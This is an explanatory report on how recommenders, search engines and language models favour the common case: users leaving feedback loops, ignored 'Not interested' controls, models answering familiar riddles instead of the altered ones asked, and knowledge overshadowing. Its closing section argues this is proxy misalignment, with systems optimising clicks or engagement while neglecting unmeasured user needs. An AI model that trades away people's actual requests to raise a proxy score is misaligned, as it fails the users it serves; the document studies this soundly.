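A system that minimises squared distance gives the mean instead, so the same change moves its answer only from 0 to −0.002. Using the mean doesn't necessarily protect the minority. The researchers proved that, under one plausible rule for how quickly dissatisfied users leave, even a small imbalance grows. The only other resting points are where the system gives one group exactly what it wants. They also simulated a classifier that began with similar accuracy for two equally large groups. In most runs, one group shrank and the classifier's accuracy for that group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

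One proposed remedy is to train the software only on errors above a threshold. Training squares the amount by which each error exceeds the threshold, so a few badly served people can outweigh many who are served slightly less well than they could be. The method doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. In a simulation, it kept accuracy at about 80 percent for the smaller group.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the remedy on software that suggests the next word as a person types. They trained it on tweets in African-American English and standard American English, mixed in various proportions, and collected 1,000 responses from paid workers who retyped tweets with its help. They then used the responses to simulate how the two user groups would change over time. For the minority dialect, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the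 system rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for the majority. The workers only said whether they would continue, so the study didn't observe anyone leaving. The method also can't distinguish a neglected minority from random noise or deliberate sabotage, because all three produce large errors.

In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) modelled a recommender that guesses whether each visitor prefers popular or niche items. A correct guess makes that type of user more likely to return, and a wrong guess makes them less likely to. The researchers proved that if the two types look similar enough in the data, the system drifts toward losing the niche users when the share of users who prefer popular items is above a threshold. Under a further condition, it eventually loses all of them.

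The threshold can be below one half. In the standard simulation it was 35 percent, so the niche users left when half of all users preferred popular items but stayed when only a quarter did. The threshold can also change during a simulation. In one run, both types of user at first became more likely to return, but the threshold then fell from 53 to 49 percent. This was just below the 50 percent of users who preferred popular items, and the niche users left. Early figures on how many users return could therefore be misleading.

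If the two types of user differ clearly enough in the data, both stay, whatever proportion of users each makes up. The system's objective is the same whether or not they differ clearly, so in this model niche users leave partly because the system can't distinguish them from the other type.

The researchers also examined about 410 million records from a commercial music service. Close to half of the listeners who mostly chose niche songs stopped using it for at least 30 days, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. This agrees with the model, but niche listeners may have left for other reasons, such as a catalogue that lacked their music. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found many active niche users, possibly because those who stay long enough to build up a record get better recommendations, while the others leave early. Neither group of researchers tested this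 explanation.

### When users reject a recommendation

Recommenders can also discount users' direct feedback. Ricks and McCrosky (2022) tested YouTube's user controls in *Does This Button Work?*, a study for Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. They recruited 22,722 volunteers, who installed a tool that recorded their recommendations and let them reject videos. In a randomised experiment, the researchers measured how well different YouTube controls prevented "bad recommendations", meaning videos similar to one the person had rejected. Research assistants and a machine-learning model judged the similarity.

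YouTube's most effective control was "Don't recommend channel", which prevented 43 percent of bad recommendations, according to Mozilla. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29 percent, "Dislike" 12 percent and "Not interested" 11 percent. One volunteer removed a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch every week. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending videos with similar titles, about people who had swallowed things such as lava lamps and glow sticks.

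YouTube replied that its controls apply to a single video or channel, not a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. The news site ForkLog reported that YouTube also wanted to keep users out of an information bubble. Tubefilter (2022) pointed out that the volunteers may not be typical of YouTube's users, and that Firefox competes with Google's Chrome browser.

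If YouTube's description is right, the buttons worked roughly as designed, and the 11 percent figure partly reflects a difference between that design and what people expect "Not interested" to do. A person who presses the button may be rejecting the video, the channel or the subject, but the button doesn't let them specify which. The study is good evidence that YouTube gave these instructions little weight. It didn't measure whether the unwanted videos were popular, so it doesn't show that YouTube replaced an unusual request with a common one. In the cookie dough case, YouTube seems to have based the videos on the person's own viewing history.

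Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found much stronger effects on TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They trained automated accounts in the mobile app to receive cooking videos, then copied the viewing histories to new accounts so that they could compare different responses from the same starting point. Among the next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5 percent for accounts that kept watching it, 16 percent for those that skipped it, and 4.75 percent for those that marked each cooking video "Not interested". The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history of watching cooking videos.

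The researchers repeated the comparison 15 times, using cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics, and the button worked significantly better than skipping in ten of the runs. When accounts began to watch the topic again, those that had used the button were shown significantly more of it in five of the 15 runs, and those that had only skipped were shown significantly more in 11. The topic's return isn't clearly a fault, because people do change their minds, but it is more worrying for someone who is trying to avoid betting videos and watches a few in a weak moment.

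The TikTok accounts marked every relevant video throughout the test. Few people would do that, and the option to do so is hidden in the share menu or behind a long press. The results are therefore compatible with Mozilla's, since one press may do little on either service while dozens may remove a topic. The platforms and years also differ, so the comparison doesn't show that such controls have improved since 2022.

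Few people use these controls. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that most platforms said fewer than 10 percent of their users do, although platform staff said the controls sometimes provide useful information. If 3 percent of users press a button, a model that ignores it can be wrong about all of them with little effect on its average error. People may use the controls less partly because they have weak effects. One participant interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) said that after she used "Not interested", closely related posts stopped but loosely related ones kept coming, so she used it less.

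## Why language models answer the familiar version of a question

Language models learn from text that repeats some questions thousands of times, and they sometimes answer one of those questions when a user has asked something slightly different. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Riddle Riddle* by pairing 30 riddles from the internet with altered versions that sound like riddles but have plain answers. One original riddle is how a cowboy could ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The expected answer is that Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, the next day, so a model that brings up the horse to explain this has answered the original riddle instead.

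The researchers put all 60 questions to nine models ten times each, and gave six questions each to 100 adults. The models got 84.9 percent of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones. People got 50.5 percent of the genuine riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones right. In 90.8 percent of the models' errors on altered questions, the model had treated the question as a trick question. All nine models ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers.

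To test whether the models had memorised the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the more likely it was to fail on the altered version. But memorisation doesn't make the failure inevitable, since Gemini scored 86.0 percent on the altered questions while Claude, which had reproduced the same share of riddles, scored 34.6 percent.

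The comparison with people is weakened because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so most participants had no familiar answer to fall back on. Someone who had heard the cowboy riddle many times might bring up the horse too. The wording also hints at a trick, since "How is this possible?" is an odd question about a stay from Sunday to Monday. Fascendini and colleagues accept that it may be rational to expect a trick, given the riddles in the training text, but reply that the models still fail to check whether the question contains one. The people in the study saw the same hint and usually gave the plain answer.

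### Arithmetic and logic puzzles

Two studies from 2025 found the same pattern in other puzzles. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, most at elementary school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet. On average, models scored 52 points lower on the altered problems, and warning them to follow the literal wording recovered only about five of those points.

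| Test | Who answered | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, April 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% |
| | OpenAI o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% |
| Fascendini and colleagues, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| | People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The two tests use different questions, so the table doesn't show how much models improved from one to the other. In the 2025 test, models did worst on 32 altered problems that had no solution. None of the leading models recognised that a problem had no solution in more than 15 percent of its attempts.

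Yan and colleagues also tested models on 57 pairs of original and altered questions about images, many based on famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5 Preview answered 91.2 percent of the original questions correctly but only 17.9 percent of the altered ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse on the originals (57.5 percent) but better on the altered ones (33.7 percent). The researchers noticed that OpenAI's models often named the famous illusion in their answers, while Claude usually did not. Identifying the source of a picture evidently helps a model answer the standard question but makes it more likely to miss a changed detail.

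In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 well-known logic puzzles. They report that leading models were almost perfect on the originals. On the variations, OpenAI's o3 scored 59.7 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4 percent and GPT-4o 29.5 percent. The models often repeated the original solution even though it no longer fitted the puzzle.

Some of the altered puzzles are strained, however. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The heat rules out the stock answer, that the river is frozen. The researchers later reworded the question to ask whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely. A model that fails on the open-ended version may not be repeating a memorized answer, because few people would think of a bald dog either.

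In all three studies, the familiar version is surely more common in books and on websites than the altered one. Nobody has counted how often people ask a chatbot either version, and few people have a practical reason to ask the altered ones. The studies therefore show that models can substitute a familiar question for an unfamiliar one, but not how often this happens to users.

### The car wash question

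A more practical example spread on social media in February 2026. A user wanted to wash a car, said the car wash was 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. It also cites a test of 53 models by the company Opper AI, in which only five answered correctly across repeated attempts. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times and got no correct answers. A template that made the model state the task first raised the score to 85 percent.

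This question differs from the altered riddles because it doesn't state the important fact. The user mentions washing the car but doesn't say that the car has to come along. A model that recommends walking seems to be answering the more common question of how to travel 50 meters.

Li and colleagues looked for this in seven models whose weights anyone can download, which let them read the probability of each answer directly. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and compared a trip to the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop. A model that accounted for the need to bring the car would recommend driving to the car wash at every distance. Instead, in all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and mentioning the car wash lowered it by roughly the same amount at each distance.

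Six of the models recommended walking to a car wash 100 meters away and switched to driving only once the distance reached between 200 meters and 3 kilometers, depending on the model. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but its preference for walking was weak even for a coffee shop 10 meters away, so its correct answer is poor evidence that it took the car into account.

A matched pair of questions can expose this kind of accidental success. If the user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is the better answer, and a model that always recommends driving will get it wrong. Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, in which a small edit removes an unstated requirement. In one pair, a lamp replaces a couch that is too heavy to carry. They tested the versions of ten models available in July 2026. The table gives the share of answers in which the model chose the option needed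 to meet the requirement, such as driving.

| Who answered | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

A perfect score is a difference of 100 points. All ten models applied a requirement that was absent more often than they missed one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but in 18 percent of its answers it applied one that was absent. The human score is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to decide which pairs to keep.

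Models still had more trouble with questions like the original viral question, in which something has to be at the destination. They met that requirement 73 percent of the time, compared with 92 to 100 percent for other kinds of requirement. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, they recommended driving in only 46 percent of answers. The viral question may have entered the models' training data, which would make them look better at such questions than they are.

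Language models can also fail after noticing the important fact. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with figures added to prompt a calculation. GLM-5.1 never mentioned the problem in 28.6 percent of its answers. In another 44.0 percent, it pointed the problem out and then did the task anyway. The best model in this July 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 percent of cases. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that an AI model had already failed.

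### Knowledge overshadowing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation that covers questions about facts as well as puzzles. A prompt often contains several conditions, and the model may ignore one because a more frequent association dominates. They call this knowledge overshadowing. If A and B are two conditions and y is a possible answer, A overshadows B when

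p(y|A,B) ≈ p(y|A)

The left side is the probability of y when the prompt contains conditions A and B, and the right side is its probability when the prompt contains only A. If the two are about equal, adding B barely changes how likely y is.

In one of the group's later examples, a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered "Kim Jong Un". Here A is "famous in North Korea" and B is "singer". The table gives invented probabilities for two possible answers.

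| Answer | Without "singer" | With "singer", if the model ignores it | With "singer", if the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong Un | 60% | 55% | less than 1% |
| A well-known singer | 1% | 2% | 40% |

The probabilities in the third column are close to those in the second, so the word "singer" had little effect compared with the rest of the prompt. The model's most likely answer is still the most famous North Korean.

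A model can meet the definition of overshadowing without making a mistake, because equal probabilities are a fault only if the condition ought to change the answer. Adding "please" to a question, for example, should leave the probabilities nearly unchanged. Popularity isn't part of the definition, so the claim that frequent associations cause overshadowing needs separate evidence.

Some of the evidence comes from OLMo, an open model with public training text. When Zhang and colleagues asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. The count probably missed some mentions of women, since the model also named Fei-Fei Li. When asked who was *not* a physicist known for relativity, OLMo named Albert Einstein.

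Such examples can't separate the effect of frequency from that of everything else in the training text. The researchers therefore trained existing models further on invented facts and controlled how many examples of each kind the models saw. They divided how often a model gave the common answer to the rare question by how often it gave that answer to the common question. In Llama-2-7B, this ratio rose from 45.7 percent when common examples outnumbered rare ones by 10 to 1 to 70.5 percent at 100 to 1, for questions about when an event happened. For questions with a negation, it rose from 72.7 percent to 83.0 percent over the same range.

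### Popularity, length and model size

In 2025 the group proposed a formula for these errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, relate the error rate R to three quantities:

- P, the relative popularity, is the number of training examples of the common fact divided by the number of examples of the rare one.
- L, the relative length, is the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing words. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one word out of seven makes the difference, so L is 7.
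- S is the size of the model, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

For popularity, the law is

R = α log(P/P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants that the researchers estimate from data. The formulas for length and model size have the same form, with their own constants. Each doubling of P raises the error rate by the same amount, so going from 10 to 1 to 20 to 1 adds as much as going from 50 to 1 to 100 to 1.

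Relative length may help explain why altered riddles are so difficult. Only one of the 20 words in the altered cowboy question differs from the original, so L is 20 if one counts words. In "lewis county non emergency number", one of the five words makes the difference. By this law, all else being equal, a model should be more likely to lose the distinguishing word in the riddle than in the query.

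To test the law, the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, so they knew exactly how common each pattern was. They varied one quantity at a time, with popularity ratios from 2 to 1 to 100 to 1 and models of up to 13 billion parameters. They then used the fitted formulas to predict error rates in models trained further on invented facts in ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0 percent of the true rate, so a true error rate of 50 percent would typically give a prediction of about 46 or 54 percent.

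That is a good result for such a simple formula, but it can't hold at every scale, because a logarithm keeps growing while R has a practical ceiling near 100 percent. In the group's 2024 experiments with random tokens, Llama-2-7B had already reached 100 percent at a ratio of 100:1. The increases also weren't always regular. In the questions about event times, the same model's error rate rose by 8.4 points when the ratio went from 25:1 to 50:1, and by 11.7 points when it doubled again.

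The researchers couldn't test the law properly on commercial models because they don't know what those models trained on. They could only lengthen prompts and see whether the answers changed. GPT-4o correctly answered that a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box has no chance of being alive when the box is opened. When a longer prompt described the rest of the thought experiment, GPT-4o put the chance at 50 percent, even though the cat was still dead at the start. This result fits the law, but it is a single example.

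The definition also suggests a remedy: the software can compare each answer's probability with and without a word in the prompt, and favour answers that the word makes more likely. In the invented example, adding "singer" lowers the probability of Kim Jong Un from 60 to 55 percent and raises that of the well-known singer from 1 to 2 percent. Scoring each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities puts the singer first. On a test in which models must end a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar word, the researchers' version of this method raised a Llama-2 model's score from 28.8 to 41.9 percent, though most answers were still wrong.

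### How overshadowing changes during training

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tracked the error throughout training in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*. They trained models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on sequences of random tokens and tested them after every pass through the data. Early on, the models often gave the common answer to almost all of the rare prompts. With more training, the rate of this error usually fell back to zero.

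One explanation is that training reduces total error. Suppose there are 100 common examples for every rare one. At first, learning the common examples removes by far the most error. Once the model gets those right, the rare examples account for most of the remaining error, and further training mostly improves the answers to them. Consistent with this, the measured error rate began to fall as the rare examples' share of the remaining error approached its peak.

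In these experiments, overshadowing peaked sooner in larger models, but they also recovered sooner. Whether larger models overshadow more therefore depends on when in training they are compared, because a large model can look worse than a small one at one point and better at another. Larger datasets slowed the recovery because the model had more rare examples to learn.

Huang and colleagues also examined attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on the others. They extracted the connections that mattered most for telling a rare prompt from a common one. Heads that focused strongly on the distinguishing tokens appeared among these connections as overshadowing declined, and some dropped out as it increased. In one example, the full model gave the common answer, but a version with only the most important connections gave the rare one. The model evidently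 contained the information needed for the right answer, but other connections had outweighed it.

The recovery may be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory. The test sequences were random, so a model could learn the rare ones only by memorising them over repeated passes. Memorising them doesn't show that the model would respond to a distinguishing word in a question it had never seen. Huang and colleagues suggest that overshadowing persists in large commercial models because their training data are so vast and varied that rare facts never get enough attention, but they did not test this directly.

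### Lesser-known people with famous names

Systems that look up documents before answering can confuse a person with a famous namesake. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, measured this with a test called AmbER. The test includes two people named Abe Lincoln, the American president and a trombonist. The question "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" contains enough information to identify the trombonist, but one of the systems they tested ranked the president's page first and the trombonist's page sixth.

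For each name, the test includes questions about the most famous bearer and less famous ones, with fame measured by Wikipedia page views. A system that returns the president for every question about an Abe Lincoln therefore can't pass.

The researchers tested four retrieval systems on about 80,000 questions, claims and other short inputs. On questions about people, the embedding retriever DPR put the right page first 19.6 percent of the time for the most famous person and 7.9 percent for the others. The best system, Bootleg, which is built to match names to people and things, did so 77.1 and 59.1 percent of the time.

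A system can miss the right page without confusing two people, so the researchers counted how often it ranked a namesake's page above the right one. DPR did this for 2.6 percent of questions about the most famous person with a given name and 27.0 percent of questions about less famous people with the same name. This is direct evidence of substitution because it shows which wrong subject replaced the right one.

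Word matching helped with rare names in EntityQuestions, but it did not help here. An older formula that scores pages by the words they share with the query ranked a namesake above the right person in 76.1 percent of questions about lesser-known people. Word matching can find Arve Furset by his unusual name, but both Lincolns have the same name, and only words such as "instrument" distinguish them. All these systems date from 2021 or earlier, so the results do not show how often current search engines or chatbots make this mistake.

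### Answers generated inside search engines

A search engine that writes its own answers can lose a distinguishing word at more steps than a chatbot that answers from memory. A language model may first expand or rewrite the query, often into several searches. The engine then retrieves pages, and a language model summarises them.

Suppose someone asks which instrument Abe Lincoln played, meaning the musician rather than the president. The first model might expand the name to "Abraham Linc​oln", which is sensible for most people who type it, but every search would then be about the president. If the model leaves the name unchanged, the retrieval system might still rank the president's pages above the musician's. Even if it finds the musician's page, the summary could draw on pages about the president retrieved with it, or on what the language model learned in training.

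Small losses at each stage add up. If each of the three stages independently preserves the distinction 95 percent of the time, and no later stage repairs an earlier loss, the distinction reaches the final answer about 86 percent of the time. But running several searches can reduce the risk of losing it. If only one of four searches keeps the distinguishing word, the right page may still be among the results, and the model can use it if it summarizes them carefully.

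Some evidence suggests that older models, at least, can lose the right answer at the last stage, when they summarise what the search found. In one test from a 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues gave models a question and a passage whose answer conflicted with what the models had learned in training. A small Llama-2 model gave the passage's answer only 8.5 percent of the time, and a small Mistral model did so 12.6 percent of the time. The group's remedy raised these figures to 26.8 and 27.7 percent. A summariser with this weakness could be given the right page and still produce the more familiar answer. Current search engines use far more capable models, so it is unclear how large the problem is today.

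Audits of generated answers, such as the Oumi study of AI Overviews, have mostly checked whether an answer is correct or has good sources, so they don't measure how often a model answers a more familiar question than the one asked. An audit with matched pairs of ordinary queries could measure this.

The auditor could also use the pages an answer cites to help find the cause of an error. If the answer about Abe Lincoln cites only pages about the president, the engine probably switched to the president while rewriting the query or retrieving pages. If the answer cites the musician's page but describes the president, the error arose in the summary. To tell a rewriting error from a retrieval error, the auditor would also need to know which searches the engine ran.

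## Whether serving the common case is a misaligned objective

Developers can't directly measure whether people got what they wanted, so they measure something else, such as clicks, return visits or raters' scores. Alignment researchers call these stand-ins proxies. One explanation for substitution is that the proxies are bad, so a system can score better on them while still failing people who ask unusual questions.

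According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), an AI system is misaligned whenever it chooses its behavior by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the relevant humans. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) separates two ways this can happen. Outer alignment fails when the objective is badly specified, and inner alignment fails when the objective is sound but the system ends up doing something else. The claim about proxies concerns outer alignment.

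### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds:

| Kind | How the proxy fails | Possible example in search |
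|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The highest scores are partly lucky errors | A page with three clicks on a rare query takes first place by chance |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in conditions where the proxy no longer follows the goal | Long visits usually indicate interest, but the longest come from people who can't find the answer |
| Causal | The optimiser's own action changes the proxy without serving the goal | A page gets more clicks after moving to first place, though it is no better |
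| Adversarial | Other people exploit the proxy for their own ends | A site owner fills a page with popular search terms |

The adversarial kind fits spam, but the causal kind fits the vegan cake example best, because the engine's own ranking produced most of the vegetarian recipe's clicks.

Regressional errors are largest for rare queries, because these get few clicks and a few clicks are weak evidence of quality. If the errors have the same variance as true quality, a page that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better than average. If their variance is nine times as large, the page is on average 1 point better. But these errors can favour any page, so they don't explain why the popular answer wins.

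Substitution only partly fits the extremal kind of Goodhart effect. A person with a rare need is outside the conditions in which developers checked their proxy, but optimisation didn't put that person there. A proxy can also be bad for rare queries from the start, in which case optimisation has no relationship between proxy and goal to break. Substitution could therefore be proxy misalignment without being a Goodhart effect.

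### The argument in four steps

The case for calling substitution a form of misalignment runs as follows:

1. Developers select systems by measured behavior, averaged over users.
2. That average can rise while specific questions go unanswered.
3. Further optimisation of the same average doesn't close the gap.
4. Substitution is therefore a form of proxy misalignment.

### What developers measure

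Social media feeds fit the first step well. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten types of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Companies have good reason to measure what users do instead of trusting their own judgement. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve.

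The misaligned-objective explanation fits Google's search engine less well, because Google also relies on human raters. It trains RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed partly on their ratings, according to trial slides from the US Department of Justice (2023). It also sets yearly goals for IS, its rating-based quality score, according to a company court filing quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*. A rater who reads the query can notice that a result ignores the word "non", while click counts reflect the error only if it changes how users behave.

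Google still averages the ratings over many queries, so any one rare query barely affects the average. But rare queries together make up about a third of Google's volume. If Google substituted popular answers in 3 percent of them, a general fix would improve about 1 percent of all searches. Averaging therefore gives developers a good reason to look for a method that fixes many rare queries, though little reason to fix just one.

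The first step applies least to language models, because their initial training on text doesn't depend on users' behavior. That training alone may lead a model to answer the familiar version of a riddle instead of the one asked, even if nobody rewarded it for pleasing the average user.

### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

The best-known evidence for the second step comes from an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug showed some users very poor results. People searched again because the first results hadn't helped, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were relatively more useful. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent. Bing's executives had chosen its share of all queries and its revenue per search as long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success.

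To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose someone has ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries. If worse results raise this to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. If the person then loses patience and cuts back to eight sessions, the total falls to 17.6. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the key measure, reasoning that satisfied people come back. Fewer queries per session is an improvement only if people still finish their tasks, because a drop can also mean that they gave up.

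The accident shows that a respectable measure can rise while search gets worse. It is weaker evidence about substitution, because the bug harmed results in general rather than for rare queries in particular. Kohavi and colleagues were confident that the gains would not last, but they supported this by comparing Bing to a shop that raises its prices and later loses customers. They did not follow the affected users to check.

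Sessions per user would probably have revealed the bug if the experiment had run long enough, but it is less likely to reveal substitution. Someone who gets the wrong answer to one unusual question in fifty searches will probably keep using the engine, especially if the answer looked right.

### Google's test of worse results

In 2020, Google deliberately degraded large parts of its search ranking for about three months, including Navboost and its system for synonyms. According to the District Court's 2024 findings, the experiment tested a loss of one point of IS, Google's measure of search quality, which is about twice the loss from removing all of Wikipedia. Global search revenue fell by only 0.66 to 0.99 percent. The court concluded that Google could make search significantly worse without losing significant revenue, and counted this as direct evidence of monopoly power.

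Google asked the appeals court in October 2026 to reverse the verdict, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. Both sides have appealed and asked the court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

Ryan Moulton, the Google engineer who set up the experiments, thinks the judge misread them. In May 2025 posts reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, he said that the numbers were big and that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse. He also argued that the quality score and the growth measure are both noisy, so comparing them understates the real effect. Pandu Nayak had testified that a larger drop in quality might cause a disproportionately larger loss of traffic.

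Whether 1 percent is small depends on the comparison. On $100 billion of revenue, the fall would be $660 million to $990 million, a strong reason not to let search deteriorate. But Bing (2013) reported that its experiments quite often unintentionally moved revenue by 1 percent in either direction.

Revenue moved in the same direction as quality at Google and in the opposite direction at Bing. Google's three months may have been long enough for people to start searching less. The Google result counts against the idea that worse results raise revenue, at least over that period. It also suggests that a company would earn little by fixing a rare fault. If a fix raised the IS score by 0.02 points, revenue would rise by about 0.02 percent at the same ratio, which an ordinary experiment might not detect.

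### What Twitter users said they wanted

An average can also rise while one category gets worse. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-based feed. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked each person, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

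People slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement-based feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed. The engagement-based feed selected much angrier political tweets, and tweets that made people feel worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that this feed made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, the company's measure did not match what users said they wanted.

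This is good evidence for the second step in general, but political tweets are not rare requests, and stated wishes are not the same as true welfare. When the researchers ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's stated wishes, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Twenty tweets are too few to show what a full feed based on stated wishes would contain. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

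### Whether more optimisation closes the gap

The third step is the weakest, because better optimisation of average satisfaction ought to help people with clear but unusual queries. People who type "lewis county non emergency number" don't compete with those who leave out "non", since the engine can return a different page for each query. Giving the first group the right number raises the average without making the second group's results worse. If the measure captured true satisfaction and the system had enough data and capacity, the system would never substitute a popular answer when the wording was clear. Ambiguous queries are different because people with different needs have to share one page, as the ranking example with ten slots showed.

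The third step therefore holds only if either the system's limits force a trade-off between common and rare queries, or the measure omits something users value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when both are true.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" models a person who values several features of the world and a robot that can raise or lower each of them. The person gives the robot a measure that covers only some of the features. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually has to lower the other features to keep raising the measured ones. In one example, the designers of a content recommender care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but measure only the first two. The total value of all four rises at first, then levels off and falls.

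A search engine with two features works in much the same way. Suppose its designers value the sum of its quality scores on common and unusual questions, but measure only the score on common ones. Each score must be at least zero, and the squares of the two scores can add up to at most 100.

| Stage of optimisation | Common questions | Unusual questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 9 |
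| Resources run out | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Later | 9.5 | 3.1 | 12.6 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Until its resources run out, the engine gets better at common questions without getting worse at unusual ones. After that, each gain on common questions causes a loss on unusual ones that outweighs it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that in some circumstances the total eventually falls below any given level, however good the starting point. This requires that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any given amount, the set of possible states worth at least that much must be closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns on every feature can be enough, if values and costs add up across features and each increase has some minimum cost. At least one omitted feature must also be able to fall very low.

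That last condition matters for search. In the table, quality on unusual questions can't fall below zero, so the engine ends with a total of 10, still better than its initial 9. If the worst outcome is an unanswered trivia question, an engine can neglect such questions and still do more good than harm. Dangerous answers to rare medical questions would come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions.

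The theorem also assumes that the measure leaves a feature out completely, whereas an average over all queries gives rare ones a small weight. If the designers in the example gave 90 percent of the weight to common questions and 10 percent to unusual ones, the best scores would be 9.9 for common questions and 1.1 for unusual ones, which is bad for people with unusual questions but better than zero. Clicks, however, may completely omit whether a page answered the question the person asked, as when someone follows the vegetarian recipe without noticing the eggs.

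Some repairs force a trade-off. When researchers retrained the DPR retriever to find the birthplaces of little-known people, it got worse at ordinary search questions. But a more capable system can improve on both kinds of question, which is like raising the example's limit above 100.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the bad outcome. One is to prevent the robot from changing any feature the measure omits, which is hard when nobody has a full list of those features. The other is to keep updating the measure to cover whatever matters most at the time. If the robot wastes no resources, small enough improvements on such a measure also raise the total.

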